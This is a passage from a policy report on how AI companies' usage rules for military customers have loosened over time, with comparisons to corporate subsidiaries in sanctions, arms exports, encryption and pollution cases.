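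Anthropic's employees can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so an outside evaluator with full employee access couldn't either. METR could examine how Anthropic trained and tested Claude Gov if METR's agreement with the company covers that model, which is unclear. An evaluator at OpenAI might learn more, because OpenAI says it runs live classifiers on the classified network, but the evaluator would need consent from both OpenAI and the Pentagon.

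It is also uncertain whether any system card, the test report a developer publishes with a new model, covers a government variant. Judging by its title, Anthropic's June 2026 card covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, not Claude Gov. Results for a public model are a poor substitute because a government variant probably differs in its refusals and filters, which an outsider would most want to check.

Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. It could use that right to report whether government deployments were off limits, without revealing any military secrets.

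## Policy drift and the record of AI usage policies

An outside evaluator who gains access to a military deployment still has to know which rules to check it against, and companies keep changing them. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 updates to its usage policies between February 2021 and October 2026. One of them removed a ban on military use, but no entry contains the word "military".

Policy drift, the gradual loosening of a rule, can happen in several ways. A company that bans the use of its model for weapons can reword the ban, for instance to cover only weapon design. It can keep the wording and add exceptions, one customer at a time. It can leave the text alone and read it more narrowly, by deciding that software for aiming a gun doesn't count as part of a weapon. Or its staff can stop applying the rule.

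The political scientist Jacob Hacker used the word "drift" more narrowly in a 2004 article on the American welfare state. He says a policy drifts when the world changes and nobody updates the text, so the same words have a different effect. A minimum wage that Congress leaves alone buys less each year, and its opponents can weaken it just by blocking a rise. AI rules can drift in the same way because models improve so fast. Permission to "analyse documents" meant summarising a report in 2023, but it now covers a team of AI agents searching an agency's entire archive.

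Scott Snook, a scholar of organisations, coined the term "practical drift" in a study of a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. During three years of mostly quiet patrols, each unit had adapted the written procedures to its own work. Helicopter crews, for example, stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. Each shortcut made sense to the unit that took it, and nobody decided to abandon the rules. In the same way, a reviewer at an AI company who has approved a hundred harmless requests from one agency may barely read the next. Outsiders will struggle to detect this drift because the published policy stays the same.

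A company changes a policy openly, rather than letting it drift, when it explains the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change before customers act on the new rule. Either process can lead to a good or bad rule, but people can argue with an open change while it is happening.

### Changes in wording and exceptions

The table lists the main public changes at three companies.

| Date | Company | What changed | Form |
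|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Pledges not to build AI for weapons or for certain surveillance | New limit |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Drops "military and warfare" from its banned uses, keeps a ban on weapons | Looser wording |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opens its Llama models to US national security users | Exception |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Treats anti-drone work as consistent with its policies | Interpretation |
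| February 2025 | Google | Removes the 2018 pledges | Looser wording |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Has a weapons ban that also names procurement and conventional weapons | Broader wording |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Supports bids in a drone-swarm contest | Interpretation |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes principles that allow some work on targeting | Open change |

OpenAI prohibited all military use when Shoker joined the company in 2021. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reports that until January 10, 2024, the policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

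OpenAI had not announced the deletion. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said that the company wanted a clearer and more readable policy, and declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, Felix said that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That was a respectable reason, and OpenAI could have published it with the new policy. Because it emerged only after a reporter asked, the change looks more like drift than an open revision.

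Lazzaro (2024) reports in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that news of OpenAI's software projects for the Pentagon came a week after the deletion. By October, OpenAI had also partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps the government buy technology quickly.

Meta instead made an exception. Its acceptable-use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, banned military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite the ban. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a tool on an older Llama model, so the ban was probably restricting the American military more than the Chinese military. This was an open change, since Meta announced it and gave its reasons. However, the ban stayed in the policy, so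 people who read only the policy would not have learned of the exception.

In June 2018, Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Days earlier, the company had confirmed that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google said it would continue other military work, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It called its principles "concrete standards" but said it was willing to adapt its approach over time.

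In February 2025 Google replaced the list. Google's *Responsible AI* gave several reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology, common international standards had emerged, and democracies should lead in a global competition. Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But the post did not mention the earlier promises on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune (2025) reported, and a letter from the Office of Senator Markey criticised its vague language. Readers had to compare the two texts to find out what had changed. Google Public Sector had promised in 2022 to follow the company's principles, so its own limits presumably loosened on the same day.

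### The weapons ban and the drone contest

OpenAI's written ban on weapons work grew broader while the company took on work closer to weapons. In December 2024 it partnered with the arms maker Anduril on a project that would focus first on anti-drone systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Futurism's *Lethal Tech* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the deal "consistent with our policies". Some employees doubted that the technology could stay limited to defence.

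By October 2025, OpenAI's policy for all its services forbade "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. Three months later, the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases over six months, which begin with software development and later include acquiring targets and finally engaging them.

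Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI had partnered with two of the companies the Pentagon selected. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would do only this translation, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. DroneDJ (2026) reports that this translation was the "mission control" element of the bid led by the defence company Applied Intuition.

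An officer might say, "Send four boats round the headland and search the far side," and the model would turn this into coordinates and commands. If the officer later says, "Sink the second boat," the model does the same kind of conversion. Under a narrow reading of the policy, the model has only translated two sentences, while a broad reading makes it part of the weapon's controls and therefore covered by the word "use" in the policy. The narrow reading is plausible for the search but much harder to accept for the attack, because the order to fire reaches the boat through the model. If OpenAI's partners did not send firing orders through its system, as Bloomberg's sources imply, the company avoided the harder case.

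Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, foresaw the argument two years earlier. When OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses, she told The Intercept that a ban on "weapons" alone could let the company support military operations, as long as its work did not directly involve developing weapons. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it.

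It is harder to show that OpenAI changed its interpretation of the ban. The two projects look like steps towards a looser reading, since anti-drone systems protect people and a swarm may attack them, but OpenAI may have read the ban narrowly all along. It published no explanation of either decision that would settle this.

The principles OpenAI published in July 2026 are much more informative. In them, OpenAI describes "an evolution in our approach", rejects a firm line between offence and defence, and states that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed". It had consulted an outside expert, David Kris, and held listening sessions with staff. This comes close to an open, reasoned change of policy.

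The principles may still reinterpret an older promise. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a red line against any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Suppose a commander lets a swarm attack any missile launcher inside a ten-kilometre square for the next two hours. The red line, as worded, seems to forbid OpenAI's model from directing that swarm. The July principles might allow the attack after closer scrutiny, because they don't require humans to approve each action if humans make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI describes the February restrictions as consistent with the principles, which is true only if "autonomous" always meant a weapon without such human limits.

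OpenAI expects its later decisions to build up a body of "case law". That could prevent drift, because staff would have to reconcile each new decision with earlier ones. However, the company promises to share these precedents internally, whereas courts usually publish their judgments. In 2026, OpenAI told Amnesty International that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes national security decisions without appropriate human review. In that sentence, it did not mention that the policies had once prohibited all military use.

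### Limits that held

Google also applied successfully to the drone contest but withdrew on February 11, 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google had deleted its weapons pledge a year earlier, while OpenAI still had a weapons ban and stayed involved. A prediction based on the two companies' published rules would have been wrong about both.

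Google's official reason for leaving was a lack of "resourcing", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. A company that gives a business reason for an ethical decision avoids offending its customer but sets no public precedent that critics could cite later. The Next Web reported that, on the day the withdrawal became public, Google confirmed a classified deal that allowed "any lawful government purpose".

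Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 is the costliest known case of a company keeping a usage limit. During the dispute, Anthropic also submitted a proposal to a drone swarm contest, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), so its refusal was not a rejection of military drones.

### Whether one looser channel loosens the others

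Critics of separate usage policies may fear that looser rules in one channel, such as a subsidiary or a licensee, will eventually loosen the rules for everybody. This could happen through revenue, staff selection, shared training data or precedent in negotiations, and each should leave different evidence.

If government revenue causes a company to loosen its general rules, those rules should loosen as that revenue grows, and internal records should show managers weighing it. The known sums from OpenAI's first military agreements are small. Hopes of larger contracts may matter more, but they would also give a company that had no separate entity with looser rules a reason to loosen its general ones.

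Staff selection would change policy more slowly. Employees who object to military work would leave, others would never apply, and those who remain would accept looser rules everywhere. Signs of this would include resignations, hiring from defence companies and weaker protests. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that a petition with thousands of signatures helped to end Google's drone-footage work in 2018. In 2026 nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal, and the number later rose to about a thousand, but management did not give way.

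But Google's employees may hold the same views as before and have less influence. A former employee who resigned over the 2018 project told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists. A researcher at Google DeepMind added that many colleagues had not heard of the deal. Separating the effect of selection from that of weaker bargaining power would require years of staff surveys or records of why people left.

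Shared training data is the easiest mechanism to test. If a developer also trained its public model on examples written for a military variant, the public model would refuse fewer military questions even though its usage policy had not changed. Researchers could check for this by asking each new public version the same questions. GPT 5.2, which OpenAI released about six months after its first Pentagon award, still refused nearly all of FitzGerald and colleagues' military questions. In September 2026 The Intercept reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT still declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. One test and one prompt can't establish a trend, but neither suggests that military training has made the public product more permissive.

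If precedent in negotiations causes policies to drift, successive contracts should contain similar clauses, and negotiators should cite earlier deals. There is more evidence for this mechanism. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms for classified work to all AI companies. Nolan reports that by May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was hardly alone. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, judged that Google's contract lacked even the guarantee against some domestic surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to contain.

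However, Hegseth had already made the any-lawful-use clause a general requirement in January, so the clauses would have matched even if no company had followed another's example. The precedent also spread between companies within military work, so it doesn't show that ordinary subscribers to ChatGPT or Gemini got looser rules.

Something similar may have happened within OpenAI. On February 9, 2026, it announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that ChatGPT was coming to the Pentagon's internal portal. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had lifted many of its usage restrictions for the portal and considered a new agreement necessary for classified networks. It reached that agreement 18 days after the announcement. The first concession may have made the second easier, but the Pentagon was demanding the same clause both times.

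### What the order of events at OpenAI can prove

OpenAI's removal of its military ban is the most likely case of looser terms spreading from one channel to another. Microsoft was already offering OpenAI's models to defence customers in June 2023, seven months before OpenAI changed its own policy. This is the order we would expect if the licensee's looser terms influenced OpenAI's. OpenAI's managers could have learned from Microsoft's sales that military customers wanted the models. The sales also made it awkward for OpenAI to ban military use in its own channel while its partner offered the same models to defence customers.

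But government demand could have caused both events. Agencies that wanted GPT-4 had good reason to try Microsoft first, because it already ran a secure government cloud, and they could have approached OpenAI later. Competition could also explain the policy change, since a developer that kept a total ban would have left the whole market to its rivals. OpenAI attributed the change to its own planned work with DARPA, not to anything Microsoft's customers had done. A memo or testimony in which OpenAI's managers cited Microsoft's sales as a reason to drop the ban would be much better evidence than the order of events.

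The other cases don't fit the claim well. Meta had no known looser channel of its own before it opened Llama to national security users. Anthropic had special terms for government agencies from 2024 but still refused to give up two limits in 2026. Four months after OpenAI's first Pentagon award, its general weapons ban was worded more broadly than in January 2024. A looser channel therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for looser general rules, though three companies are a small sample.

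The record better supports the idea that rules drift *within* the military channel. Anthropic's exceptions for government agencies grew to include offensive cyber operations. OpenAI went from anti-drone systems to a swarm contest in 14 months.

### Pressure from employees and investors

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers a more general explanation for why AI companies abandon their limits. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to describe how public companies tend to abandon their social commitments. For example, a bidder might offer to buy a clean company and raise its profits by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and sell. The company's directors foresee this and start polluting first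 to deter the bidder.

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies without many small shareholders, so the chapter attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company can't replace. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which also supplied the company's computing power. The board gave way within days. Three months later, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter acknowledges that its account of the board's defeat is partly speculation.

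This theory predicts that employees with shares will favour usage policies that allow profitable contracts. The military disputes of 2026 did not fit this prediction. According to Nolan, employees at Google opposed the classified deal, and Altman apologised for OpenAI's "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it after internal dissent and customer boycotts. The theory could still hold if employees resist only when little money is at stake, as was true of the Pentagon contracts. A fairer test would be a usage rule that threatened a large part of a company's income.

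The chapter also considers tying employees' shares to safety results, as judged by an outside referee such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard doubt that such oversight works. In an abstract reproduced by LexBlog, they describe OpenAI and Anthropic as companies where self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice for the mission. They find only one earlier example, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, and conclude that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

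Ben & Jerry's best-known dispute involved the same kind of arrangement as Microsoft's sale of OpenAI's models, though one ice-cream company is weak evidence about AI. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. The next year its owner, Unilever, sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling there. The guardians could influence the company's own policy but could not stop Unilever from giving someone else the right to ignore it. A trust that wanted to prevent a particular use of an AI model would need a say over the developer's licences as well as its usage policy.

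## What arms, encryption and oil-services companies show

Companies in other industries used subsidiaries to work under a second set of rules long before AI developers could, and some of the best-known cases are in oil services, arms and encryption. In each of these cases a government had written the rule, so a company that moved work into a subsidiary was avoiding the government's limit and didn't need to loosen its own. The cases are therefore better evidence about evasion, and what ends it, than about policy drift.

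### Halliburton's subsidiary in Iran

In May 1995 the United States barred its companies from trading with Iran. The ban applied to every "United States person", meaning citizens, permanent residents, anyone in the country, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. *Dick Cheney, Iran and Halliburton*, from the Office of Senator Frank R. Lautenberg, points out that the definition did not mention foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary registered abroad could therefore work in Iran if it used no American staff and made its decisions without its parent.

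Careless drafting alone does not explain the gap. Victor Comras, who had led the State Department's sanctions work, testified in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Halliburton and U.S. Business Ties to Iran* (2007) that foreign governments had been very upset when earlier American rules applied to companies in their countries.

Halliburton, an oil-services company based in Houston, worked in Iran through Halliburton Products and Services Limited, a subsidiary registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Dubai. The subsidiary dated from 1974, 21 years before the ban, although critics spoke of companies creating subsidiaries to trade with Iran. It had about 133 employees, including 33 Iranians and no Americans. All its profit came from Iran and counted towards Halliburton's own results. The contracts Halliburton listed for the committee, some of which began before 2001, total about $215 million.

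The legal question was whether the subsidiary operated independently. Lautenberg's office found that Halliburton's online directory listed the same Dubai office suite, telephone number and fax number for two of its businesses, one of them American. Lautenberg's office also published faxes from Iranian buyers to three named people at that suite. Halliburton replied that the suite was only the subsidiary's registered address and that the subsidiary's staff worked elsewhere in Dubai. It added that none of the three people was American. Two had worked for the subsidiary, and the third probably worked for a British Halliburton company while serving as the subsidiary's corporate secretary.

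If that is right, the third man's two roles did not violate the ban, which required independence from Americans but not from the rest of the Halliburton group. A federal grand jury subpoenaed Halliburton's documents in July 2004. When the company testified in April 2007, it had heard nothing more from the Justice Department for two years.

In January 2005 Halliburton announced that it would take no new work in Iran. Its chief executive, Dave Lesar, said the business environment there was "not conducive to our overall strategy and objectives" (Los Angeles Times, 2005). Comras found this interesting because the company had always maintained that it did not control what the subsidiary did. But a parent can leave daily decisions to local managers and still decide whether to stay in a market. The 1995 rules focused mainly on the daily decisions. Comras wanted the legal test to be who could make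 the ultimate decision, and by that test hardly any wholly owned subsidiary is independent.

Shareholders acted before Congress did. In 2002 New York City's pension funds filed a shareholder proposal asking Halliburton to review the risks of its Iranian business. Halliburton responded with a report explaining why the work was legal. In January 2004 the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an investigation of the subsidiary, and over the next two years Halliburton and five other companies, including General Electric and ConocoPhillips, promised to wind down their business in Iran. Meanwhile, a proposal by Lautenberg to close the gap had failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50.

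Nothing in the Senate record suggests that the subsidiary's freedom spread to Halliburton's American operations. In 1997, Halliburton openly lobbied to change the Iran sanctions, which its chief executive, Dick Cheney, later the US vice president, publicly criticized. The lobbying failed, and the sanctions eventually became stricter.

### The law that followed the subsidiary

In August 2012 Congress extended the Iran sanctions to foreign companies that Americans own or control. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2012), an American parent owns or controls a foreign company if it holds at least half of the equity, holds a majority of the board seats, or otherwise controls the company's actions, policies or personnel decisions. A wholly owned subsidiary is therefore covered even if it runs its daily business independently. If the subsidiary breaks the rule, the government can fine the parent.

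The rule's reach has changed several times since, as the table shows.

| Period | Could an American company's foreign subsidiary trade with Iran? |
|---|---|
| May 1995 to October 2012 | Yes, if it operated independently of its parent |
| October 2012 to January 2016 | No, apart from winding down old business until March 2013 |
| January 2016 to June 2018 | Yes, under a general licence with conditions |
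| Since June 2018 | No, apart from winding down old business until November 2018 |

The general licence, which accompanied the nuclear agreement with Iran, did loosen a rule for subsidiaries. But the government announced the change, gave it a date, and revoked the licence after President Trump left the agreement.

The American embargo against Cuba already covered foreign subsidiaries, unlike the sanctions in the Iranian case. Two other Cayman Islands subsidiaries of Halliburton agreed to pay $304,706 over violations of that embargo alleged to have occurred in early 2011, according to *Halliburton Atlantic Limited and Halliburton Overseas Limited Settle Potential Civil Liability*, from OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions.

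When a rule covers subsidiaries, someone still has to make sure they understand it. Rice Lake, a Wisconsin maker of weighing equipment, paid $60,764 in a settlement that OFAC (2026) announced in August, over sales by its Italian subsidiary, Dini Argeo. Dini had sold scales to an Iranian company while the general licence was in force. When the licence ended, a Rice Lake employee told Dini's general manager in an English email that "you are prohibited from any transactions involving Iran", but Rice Lake sent no translation or explanation.

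Dini stopped selling directly to Iran, but its staff apparently thought indirect sales were still allowed. Between June 2019 and November 2021, they filled eight orders, worth about $121,500, from a distributor in the United Arab Emirates, knowing the goods would go on to Iran. The Iranian company kept emailing Dini technical questions with "Iran" in the email signature. Dini's parent, Rice Lake, learned of the sales from a tip in late 2021 and reported itself. OFAC faulted Rice Lake for giving too little guidance on indirect sales and apparently not monitoring whether Dini complied.

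An AI company could make the same mistake by sending its usage policy to a public-sector subsidiary and assuming that is enough. Staff there might refuse to sell to a banned customer but still supply a contractor who works for that customer.

An AI safety law could borrow the 2012 definition of control. California's law counts an affiliate's revenue but places its duties on the company that trained the model. If those duties also covered every company that a developer owns or controls, they would apply to Tarn Federal, the invented subsidiary that retrains its parent's model to refuse less, however little computing power it used. The definition would not cover an independent licensee, such as Microsoft when it sold OpenAI's models to defence customers. A parent could also put a subsidiary outside the definition by selling it, as the 2012 law expressly allowed. Any parent that sold by February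 2013 escaped the penalties, and a foreign buyer could keep trading with Iran.

### Bombs from Sardinia during Germany's export halt

In 2018 Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia after the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The Düsseldorf arms maker Rheinmetall owns all of RWM Italia, an Italian company that makes aircraft bombs, according to il manifesto. DW's *Is Riyadh using German weapons in Yemen?* cites these bombs as an example of German-designed weapons that were still reaching the war in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia was fighting.

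Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and a weak source, but its article *German Defence Giant Rheinmetall Continues Sales to Riyadh Despite Ban* (2018) relays an investigation by the German magazine *Stern* and the broadcaster ARD. Rheinmetall board member Helmut Merch reportedly told bankers that the halt in sales to Riyadh had "not affected" the company's two other export channels, in Italy and South Africa, and put the exports at more than €100 million a year.

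Both channels existed before the halt of 2018, so Rheinmetall did not set them up in response to it. Rheinmetall bought a majority of the South African company Denel Munitions in 2008, according to Investigate Europe's *Arming the world*. RWM Italia won an order in 2016 for bombs worth over €400 million, to be delivered over seven years. Rheinmetall did not name the customer, but Nassauer, a German researcher on the arms trade, identifies it as Saudi Arabia. Rheinmetall may still have valued both companies as a way around German rules more broadly. Nassauer explains that it could supply more customers without German licences if the products contained no German intellectual property. The bombs in the 2016 order belong to the MK80 series, originally an American design, so DW's description of the Italian bombs as German-designed may not fit this order.

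The German government could have objected more strongly than it did. One official admitted to DW, off the record, that Berlin was happy for other European countries to supply Saudi Arabia with arms while Germany's own halt on supplies lasted. Germany could thus keep its public position while an important partner still received weapons. Halliburton's critics in Congress, by contrast, wanted the company's business in Iran to stop.

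RWM Italia stopped exporting aircraft bombs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because the Italian government suspended the export licences, Sundiata Post's *German arms factory in Italy to stop Saudi Arabia, UAE bomb exports* reports. A judge in Rome later dismissed a criminal case against the company's chief executive and Italian officials, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall to face criminal complaint in Italy*.

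The South African company is also subject to South Africa's export limits instead of Germany's. A Rheinmetall spokesperson told Janes (2025) that South Africa supports exports of the company's artillery shells to NATO countries in principle but decides case by case which countries may buy them.

It is unclear whether Rheinmetall ever had its own ethical limit on Saudi sales to loosen. Germany did not loosen its rule for exports from its own territory. An AI developer that wanted to avoid one country's rules could likewise train or host a variant in another, but it would then depend on that country's government, which might change its policy.

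### RSA's programmers in Brisbane

Encryption scrambles data so that an eavesdropper can't read it. The United States used to restrict exports of strong encryption software. RSA Data Security, an American company, sold toolkits that programmers used to add encryption to their own products. Tech Monitor reported that RSA's chief, Jim Bidzos, complained that the company could compete with foreign rivals only by moving production offshore.

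In January 1999 RSA unveiled an Australian subsidiary in Brisbane. It had hired two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had written a free encryption program called SSLeay. They turned it into a commercial toolkit, which American Banker's *Australia deal sets stage for RSA encryption parley* describes as the first RSA product available outside the United States that supported keys of any length. (A longer key is harder to guess.)

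RSA did this with the government's knowledge. Its lawyers worked with the Commerce Department to set up the subsidiary, according to WilmerHale's *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*. *RSA's Australian deal* (Bellovin, 1999) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the department approved the plan on condition that no American technology or staff was used to make the product. Bellovin, a cryptographer at AT&T, still called it "an end-run around the export rules". RSA obeyed the rule as the regulator read it, but foreign customers still got the strong encryption that the rule was meant to keep from them.

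RSA's freedom in Brisbane also depended on Australian rules. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *The Australian Crypto FAQ* explains that Australia did not directly control encryption used at home but treated exports differently. In December 1998, 33 countries agreed to work towards uniform encryption rules, and Bellovin noted that this might lead Australia to tighten its own. The question mattered less after January 2000, when the United States relaxed its rules, as Mozilla recounts.

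The American rule loosened a year after RSA found a way round it, but that doesn't prove RSA caused the change. Good encryption was already available from foreign companies, and SSLeay was free. This gave RSA a reason to go to Brisbane and the government a reason to give up a restriction that mainly hurt American sellers. Similarly, Microsoft's sales to defence customers don't prove why OpenAI dropped its military ban. Unlike OpenAI, RSA had no rule of its own to loosen, since it had wanted to sell strong encryption all along.

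### A weak version that outlived its rule

During the 1990s, American software companies could export encryption if they weakened it, so some made two versions of one product. Netscape, for instance, offered a web browser with strong encryption to Americans and one with much shorter "export-grade" keys to people abroad.

A bank in Chicago with customers in Ohio and France had to communicate with both versions, so its servers supported both strong and weak encryption. After the rules changed in 2000, companies could sell strong encryption almost everywhere. Many left the weak option in their software anyway, because removing it took work and might cut off customers with old browsers.

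In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that made these leftovers dangerous. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could sometimes make an up-to-date browser and server use export-grade encryption without the user noticing. The attacker might then break the encryption and read a password or alter a page. The victims could include Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to leave with weak encryption.

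In this case the government loosened its rule, but the products were not updated to match. The same thing could happen to an AI company that builds two versions of a model, except that the dangerous leftover would probably be the permissive version. Suppose Tarn adds an account setting that switches off its cybersecurity filters for an intelligence agency. The contract ends and the staff who managed it leave, but the setting still works. Three years later, somebody steals an old administrator's password and finds the setting.

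Tarn can delete such a setting from its own servers in minutes if anyone remembers it exists, but not from copies of the weights it has delivered to others.

### How BAE Systems separates an American subsidiary from its British parent

The American government also uses corporate separation to protect military secrets that foreign-owned contractors handle. It worries that a foreign owner might obtain those secrets or harm the contractor's classified work, so officials decide which safeguards each contractor needs. When a foreign interest effectively owns or controls the contractor, they use a Special Security Agreement (Arnold & Porter, 2009).

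BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British arms maker BAE Systems plc, works under such an agreement with its parent and the US government. According to BAE Systems' *United States Suppliers*, the agreement provides for outside directors, who form a Government Security Committee with other US-based board members. The committee oversees the subsidiary's compliance with security and export rules and meets regularly with the government agencies that supervise it. Jonathan Greenert, a retired admiral who once headed the US Navy, chairs the board, according to BAE Systems' *Outside Directors*. A chief security officer is responsible for carrying out the agreement day to day.

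The British parent still owns its company. The U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* (FOCI stands for foreign ownership, control or influence) explains that the foreign shareholder keeps its own representatives on the board, with a "direct voice" in business management. The shareholder has no right to see classified information without authorisation. The directors and senior managers who deal with security must be American citizens with clearances, and the company must follow strict procedures for security and technology exports.

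The parent could press BAE Systems, Inc. to raise its profit margin on an armoured vehicle, but the parent's engineers in England could not simply ask for the armour's classified specifications. The government also inspects these companies. It expects outside directors who attend an inspection to check how the company handles visitors and to look for breaches of the agreement.

A stricter form, the proxy agreement, lets American citizens with security clearances vote the foreign owner's shares. The template *Proxy Agreement* from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that now runs the system, also requires a Government Security Committee responsible for classified and export-controlled information.

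BAE says it has a long history of successful compliance. That is the company's own judgement, but it would be hard to keep selling to the Pentagon without satisfying the inspectors. The parent did not need to tighten or loosen its own rules, because the agreement binds the subsidiary regardless of what the parent wants.

AI companies could copy parts of this. Suppose Tarn Federal had three outside directors with security clearances and a written duty to enforce Tarn's public ban on choosing targets for air strikes. They could read records on a classified network that Tarn's own staff are not allowed to see, and could report a breach to Tarn without revealing the operation. Anthropic has nothing like this for Claude Gov, whose prompts only the customer can read. Google Public Sector has had a separate board since 2022, but Google presented the board as a way to learn what government customers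 need.

The American government wants BAE's rule enforced because the committee protects the government's own secrets, and it can withdraw BAE's clearance if the committee fails. But Tarn Federal's customer may not want its rule enforced. Directors who reported an air force for choosing targets with Tarn's model would be enforcing a limit against the customer that had granted their clearances and could withdraw them.

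### What happened when parents became safer from lawsuits

Unlike these cases, *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) measures how much a corporate structure changes a subsidiary's behaviour. It studies how industrial pollution changed after *Bestfoods*, the 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up after its subsidiary.

Before *Bestfoods*, federal appeals courts in different regions disagreed about when a parent company had to pay. In that case, the Supreme Court overruled the courts that had held parents liable more easily. The decision suddenly gave parents in those regions protection but changed much less for parents elsewhere.

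Akey and Appel compared how emissions changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose emissions from a typical plant fell from 100 tonnes to 90 where the law stayed the same, but only to 96 where parent companies had gained protection. The estimated effect of the protection would be six extra tonnes, because the first group shows what would probably have happened without it. The method assumes that emissions in both groups would have changed by the same amount if the Court had not acted.

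Toxic emissions rose by 5–9% at the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, compared with the others. These subsidiaries invested less in equipment and processes that reduce pollution, and Akey and Appel found no sign that they raised production. In slides on the study, they add that subsidiaries in weaker financial health drove the increase. This makes sense, because a subsidiary with plenty of money has to pay for its own clean-up whether or not its parent is protected. The estimate depends somewhat on the analysis. In a March 2018 draft, Akey and Appel put the increase at 10%.

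A newer study found that adding one layer to a corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This figure is much larger than the earlier one, but it measures something else. It is also weaker evidence of cause and effect than the comparison around *Bestfoods*, because groups with many layers may differ from simpler ones in other ways, such as owning dirtier plants.

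Akey and Appel did not study companies' written environmental policies, so we can't tell from their results whether parent companies loosened their rules. But a plant can delay replacing a worn-out filter without changing its clean-air policy. The study is therefore a closer example of drift in practice than the other cases, and it suggests that legal protection alone can cause such drift.

For an AI company, the equivalent of spending on pollution equipment is spending on classifiers, monitoring staff and tests of each model variant. If the finding holds for AI, a parent that is protected from claims against its public-sector subsidiary will spend somewhat less on that subsidiary's safeguards, especially if the subsidiary has few assets of its own. A 5–9% effect would be worth correcting but would hardly be a collapse in safety. The figure itself shouldn't be applied to AI, because factories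 had decades of experience with clean-up costs, whereas courts have barely begun to decide who pays for harm that a model helps to cause.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bombs and drilling crews are much easier to follow than model weights. RWM Italia needed a factory and Italian export licences, so when Italy suspended the licences, the shipments stopped. Halliburton needed people on site, and two months after it announced its withdrawal from Iran, an NBC crew filmed someone at an Iranian gas field in a uniform with the company's name on it. A developer needs to copy its weights to a subsidiary or licensee only once, at almost no cost. A regulator that later forbids the arrangement can stop updates and support, but the recipient may still have a working model.

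This difference disappears if the parent keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only access. The parent can then cut off a customer faster than Italy could stop a shipment of bombs, unless a contract or a government order prevents it. For AI, where the model runs may therefore matter more than which company in the group signs the contract.

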